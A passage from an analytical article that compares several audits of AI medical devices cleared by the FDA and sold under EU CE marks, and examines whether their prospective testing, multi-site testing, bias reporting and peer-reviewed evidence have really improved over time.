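The median sample size was 300 in both audits that reported one, but each median covers only the devices whose summaries gave a sample size, 71 in one audit and 323 in the other.

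These rows are not a reliable timeline. Prospective testing appears to become more common after 2020 and then less common, but the intervals overlap, so chance could plausibly explain the differences. Companies also appear to disclose less about hospitals, sample sizes and patient groups, and chance can't explain the increase in missing site numbers. But Li and colleagues applied one rule to the summaries from every year and found that companies had become much more likely to mention multi-site testing, so the apparent decline in disclosure must have a cause other than chance or growing secrecy.

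### Why the counts don't form a trend

One problem is that the audits overlap heavily, so each later audit averages recent devices with a large block of older ones. Suppose that in the audit by Lin and colleagues, 3% of the 437 older devices and 15% of the 254 newer ones had a prospective test. The overall share would be 7.4%, so a fivefold improvement would look like a rise from about 3% to 7%. But a similar rise could also appear without any improvement, because Wu and colleagues used a narrower definition of a prospective study.

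The overlap also makes the identical counts of 53 hard to believe. If both teams had read the shared summaries in the same way, none of the 212 devices added in the later audit could have had a prospective test. Even if just 3% of such devices had one, the chance that none of the 212 did would be only about 1 in 600. The teams must have disagreed about some of the shared summaries, because Lin and colleagues found six randomized trials and Windecker and colleagues found 12. If the six extra trials had come from the added devices, the prospective total would have risen to at least 59.

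Teams disagree even more about what counts as clinical testing. *FDA Approval of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Devices in Radiology* (Sivakumar, Lue and Kundu, 2025) found it for 208 of 717 radiology devices (29%) that the FDA had authorized by June 2024. The audit of 903 devices ended two months later and found a clinical study for 505. Even if all 211 of its devices outside radiology had a study, 294 of its 692 radiology devices (42%) must have had one too. If the two results were plotted by date, the share of radiology devices with clinical testing would appear to rise by almost half in two months.

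Sivakumar and colleagues also counted 33 devices (4.6%) with prospective testing, but only 15 of these had "clinical testing" as well, so they must have classed some tests as prospective but not clinical.

The mix of devices also changed. According to Alshahrani, radiology's share of authorizations rose from 62% in 2016–2019 to 86% in 2020–2022, then fell to 77%. If 5% of radiology devices and 10% of other devices had a prospective test, the rise in radiology's share would lower the overall share with a prospective test from 6.9% to 5.7%, even if no company changed how it tested. This effect is small, as are the differences between the audits.

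### Devices before and after 2021

A comparison within one audit avoids some of these problems, because the same people read the older and newer summaries using the same codebook. In 2021 the FDA called for more transparency and for closer monitoring of safety and bias. Lin and colleagues split their devices at that year to see whether reporting had changed. (The older group includes some devices from 2021.)

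| What the team found | Older devices (437) | Newer devices (254) |
|---|---|---|
| Timing of data collection | 172 (39.4%) | 133 (52.4%) |
| Efficacy results | 104 (23.8%) | 91 (35.8%) |
| Bias check (results by patient group) | 11 (2.5%) | 49 (19.3%) |
| "Clinical" outcomes | 5 (1.1%) | 28 (11.0%) |
| Test data available online | 7 (1.6%) | 72 (28.4%) |
| Results of a safety assessment | 161 (36.8%) | 34 (13.4%) |
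| Peer-reviewed paper | 191 (43.7%) | 81 (31.9%) |

All of these differences are too large to be explained by chance. For newer devices, companies reported more about how they tested them and who the patients were, but less about safety.

The proportion of prospective to retrospective tests did not change significantly. This comparison presumably covers only the 305 devices whose summaries gave the timing, of which 53 (17%) had prospective data. With so few devices, the margin of error on the difference between the two groups is about nine percentage points, so the audit could have missed a moderate change.

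The choice of denominator affects this comparison. Suppose that, in both groups, 17% of the devices whose companies reported when they collected their data had been tested prospectively. About 30 of the 437 older devices (6.8%) and 23 of the 254 newer ones (9.1%) would then have a prospective test on record. Dividing by all devices would make prospective testing look more common among newer devices, even though companies had only become more likely to report when they collected their data.

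The rise in bias checks is probably real, although the starting figure looks too low. Wu and colleagues found results for patient subgroups in 17 summaries up to the end of 2020. Nearly all of those devices should be in the later audit's older group, but that audit found only 11 there. Even if the true number were twice as high, at 22 devices (5%), the increase to 19.3% would still be large.

The drop in safety reporting is harder to interpret because the category is so broad. The paper's examples include electrical safety checks, tests of materials that touch the patient and plain accuracy tests. Some of these make sense for a wearable heart monitor but not for software that reads scans. Cardiovascular devices fell from 19% of authorizations in 2016–2019 to 8% in 2020–2022, which may explain part of the drop. But scanners and other imaging systems, which also need electrical safety tests,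 became more common over the same period.

Newer devices also had less time to appear in a peer-reviewed paper. When the team extracted its data, between July 2023 and January 2024, some of these devices had been on sale for less than a year. Time on the market probably also explains much of the difference in adverse event reports, which existed for 31 older devices (7.1%) and five newer ones (2.0%).

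### The 33 devices with "clinical outcomes"

The share of devices with "clinical" outcomes rose from 1.1% to 11.0%, but this can't be a rise in tests of whether patients do better. Across both groups, 33 devices had "clinical" outcomes, and the same audit found data on patient outcomes for only three devices in total.

The comparison probably used a broader category. One candidate is overall accuracy, which exactly 33 summaries reported, though the match may be a coincidence.

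For patient outcomes, the largest possible rise in the share of devices is from zero to 1.2% (3 of 254), which assumes that all three devices belong to the newer group. If the underlying rate had not changed, all three would still fall in that group by chance about one time in 20. Three devices are too few to show a trend, and so are the three in the August 2026 count.

### One rule for 30 years of summaries

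Li and colleagues have the longest consistent series, because they used a language model with the same instructions to analyze summaries from 1995 to 2025. The share of summaries that described a prospective evaluation stayed around 10% throughout, while the share that mentioned multi-site testing rose from 20% to more than 50%.

The team suggests that prospective testing may have stayed flat because the FDA mainly requires it for certain device classes or routes to market. Since nearly all AI devices go through 510(k) clearance, most companies have had no new reason to run a prospective study.

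The model makes mistakes, so the 10% figure is approximate. When people checked a sample of 78 summaries, they agreed with 82% of its "prospective" labels. These errors would distort the trend only if they became more or less common over time. That could happen if companies changed how they write summaries, and the researchers did not measure the model's accuracy year by year.

The rise in reported multi-site testing could reflect better testing, better disclosure or both. A company that always used scans from four hospitals might have left this out of its summary in 2018 and included it in 2024. Better disclosure alone would still help hospitals, because they could see that a device was tested at more than one site. But they couldn't conclude from it that newer devices are more likely to work on their patients.

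If the share of devices tested prospectively stays constant, the number of them still grows as the FDA authorizes more devices. The FDA's list has 18 authorizations for 2016 and 335 for 2025. If 10% had a prospective test in both years, the number with one rose from about two to more than 30, while the number without one rose from 16 to about 300. Researchers would then have far more examples of careful testing to choose from than in 2016, but a hospital that picked a device from the list at random would be no more likely to get one that a company had tested prospectively.

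### Transparency scores and demographic data

*Regulatory Approval Is Not Enough* (Salih, Díaz and colleagues, 2026) scored FDA summaries from 2021 to 2025 against FUTURE-AI, an international guideline for trustworthy AI in healthcare. The guideline has six principles: fairness, universality, traceability, usability, robustness and explainability. For example, a summary could meet the fairness principle by giving results for different groups of patients, or the universality principle by describing tests at several institutions.

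The team found no overall improvement. The odds that a summary met at least three principles rose by a factor of 1.02 each year (confidence interval 0.88 to 1.19). Compounded over the four years from 2021 to 2025, that interval runs from a 40% fall in the odds to a doubling, so the study doesn't rule out a substantial change in either direction.

Individual measures also moved in opposite directions while the total stayed flat. The share of summaries with evidence on fairness rose from 12.8% in 2021 to 33.5% in 2025. The share with evidence on usability, such as clinician feedback or tests of how clinicians work with the software, fell from 36.2% to 16.2%. The share with evidence on universality peaked at 45.5% in 2024 and then dropped sharply, which fits poorly with a steady rise in multi-site testing.

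All of these percentages leave out more than half of the summaries. The researchers started with 1,105 and excluded 586 that had no relevant evidence. Of the remaining 519, 128 (24.7%) met at least three principles, but those 128 are only 11.6% of the full set. The exclusions could also affect the trends, because if more summaries passed the screening each year, the yearly percentages wouldn't reflect that improvement in reporting.

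Data on race and ethnicity support the finding that reporting about patient groups has risen. Almarie and colleagues found that 26 of 168 summaries for devices the FDA authorized in 2024 reported race or ethnicity. They compare this 15.5% share (95% interval 10.8% to 21.7%) with 3.6% in an earlier review of 692 devices from 1995 to 2023. Most of the audits share devices, but these two do not, and the difference between them is far too large to be due to chance.

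Different teams read the two sets of summaries, so some of the gap may come from differences in how they coded them. The 2024 set was also incomplete, since the FDA's list now has 235 entries for that year. But even if none of the other 67 summaries reported race or ethnicity, the 2024 share would still be 11%.

Three teams using different rules found that companies now report more about patient groups, which makes this one of the better-supported improvements. The improvement is still modest, since most summaries from 2024 included no information on race or ethnicity.

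### Orthopaedic devices

The most dramatic improvement comes from a small set of devices. *FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence Medical Devices in Orthopaedic Surgery* reports that the three-year average share of devices without any clinical testing fell from 62.2% in 2017–2019 to 17.8% in 2022–2024. (The abstract gives the later figure as 19.7%. That is the share for ordinary 510(k) devices across all years, so it may be a copying error.)

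The earlier figure is based on only nine devices. It is the average of three yearly percentages, and the percentages in the paper fit only if those years had one, three and five devices. Four of the nine, or 44%, must then have had no clinical test. The average is higher because it gives a year with one device, which had no clinical test, the same weight as a year with five.

Of the 50 devices in 2022–2024, about nine (18%) had no clinical test, down from 44% of the early devices. That would be a real improvement, but there were so few early devices that a drop at least this large would occur by chance about one time in ten.

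The number of prospective trials clearly rose as well. Five of the six in the audit were for devices from 2022–2024, including four from 2024 alone. That is five of 50 devices (10%), compared with one of the other 20 (5%). However, one more trial among the other 20 devices would have made the two shares equal.

### Two audits of European radiology products

A team in the Netherlands audited the same market twice using the same method, which no one has done for the whole FDA list. The audits cover radiology software with a CE mark, which a product needs for sale in the European Union. The public can't see the clinical evidence that companies submit for this mark, so both audits relied on peer-reviewed papers.

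The original audit, *Artificial intelligence in radiology* (van Leeuwen, Schalekamp and colleagues, 2021), searched the literature up to May 2020 and found no peer-reviewed evidence of efficacy for 64 of 100 products. A follow-up with the same main title (Antonissen, Tryfonos and colleagues, 2025) extended the search to March 2023 and covered 173 products, 85 of which had been in the first audit.

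Both teams sorted papers by six levels of efficacy. Level 1 covers technical feasibility, and level 2 covers the accuracy of the software on its own. Level 3 covers whether the software improves a doctor's diagnosis, level 4 whether it changes treatment, level 5 whether patients do better, and level 6 whether it is worth the cost to society. The next table shows the share of products with any paper and the share with a paper at level 3 or above. The figures for new products are approximate because they are calculated from the other figures.

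| | All 100 products, 2020 | Same 85 products, 2020 | Same 85 products, 2023 | 88 newly listed products, 2023 | All 173 products, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any peer-reviewed paper | 36% | 39% | 81% | about 51% | 66% |
| Paper at level 3 or above | 18% | 20% | 43% | about 20% | 31% |

The share of products with a paper almost doubled, from 36% to 66%, but much of the increase came from older products having more time to build up research. Among the 85 products in both audits, the share rose by 42 percentage points in less than three years. In the US audit by Lin and colleagues, the share with a paper was only 12 points lower for newer devices than for older ones, so the newer ones may well catch up or even overtake them.

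In 2023, newly listed products were also more likely to have a paper than all products on the market had been in 2020, which suggests companies and researchers had begun to publish sooner. But the new products were about as likely to have a paper at level 3 or above (about 20%, compared with 18%). Nearly all the improvement at these levels came from older products.

Some of the 88 newly listed products, however, had probably been on sale before the first audit, because the follow-up reports only 72 product launches from 2020 to 2022.

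The European market also stopped growing, while the FDA's list has kept growing. The number of new products in Europe fell from 44 in 2020 to four in 2022, after the European Union introduced stricter rules. With so few new products, the average product got older and the share with papers rose. In the United States, a constant supply of new devices holds that share down, even if papers on each device appear at the same rate as before.

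The number of products with a paper changed more than the papers themselves did. This table compares the papers in the first audit with those the follow-up added.

| Type of paper | First audit (237 papers) | Added by the follow-up (421 papers) |
|---|---|---|
| Level 3 or above | 53 (22.4%) | 99 (23.5%) |
| Prospective | 45 (19.0%) | 66 (15.7%) |
| Data from several centers | 71 (30.0%) | 172 (40.9%) |
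| Scanners from several manufacturers | 59 (24.9%) | 142 (33.7%) |
| Data from several countries | 35 (14.8%) | 44 (10.5%) |
| Independent of the vendor | 116 (48.9%) | 188 (44.7%) |

Every type of study became more numerous, but only studies with data from several centers and studies with scanners from several manufacturers increased significantly as a share of the total. The follow-up added 66 prospective papers to the 45 already known, but the prospective share fell slightly, by an amount small enough to be due to chance. Papers that cover several products are counted more than once, so the number of separate studies is somewhat smaller.

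Li and colleagues found a similar pattern in FDA summaries, where multi-site testing became more common but the share of prospective studies did not grow. A company can leave the number of hospitals out of a short summary, but a journal's reviewers would normally ask for it. Since both sources show growth in multi-site testing, it is probably more than a change in what companies disclose.

Papers at level 3 or above don't necessarily show that patients benefit. A study in which radiologists read the same archived X-rays with and without AI qualifies for level 3, even though no patient's treatment changes. Antonissen and colleagues note that two large studies of AI in breast cancer screening, MASAI and PRAIM, appeared after their search ended. They add that prospective evidence of this kind remains concentrated in breast imaging.
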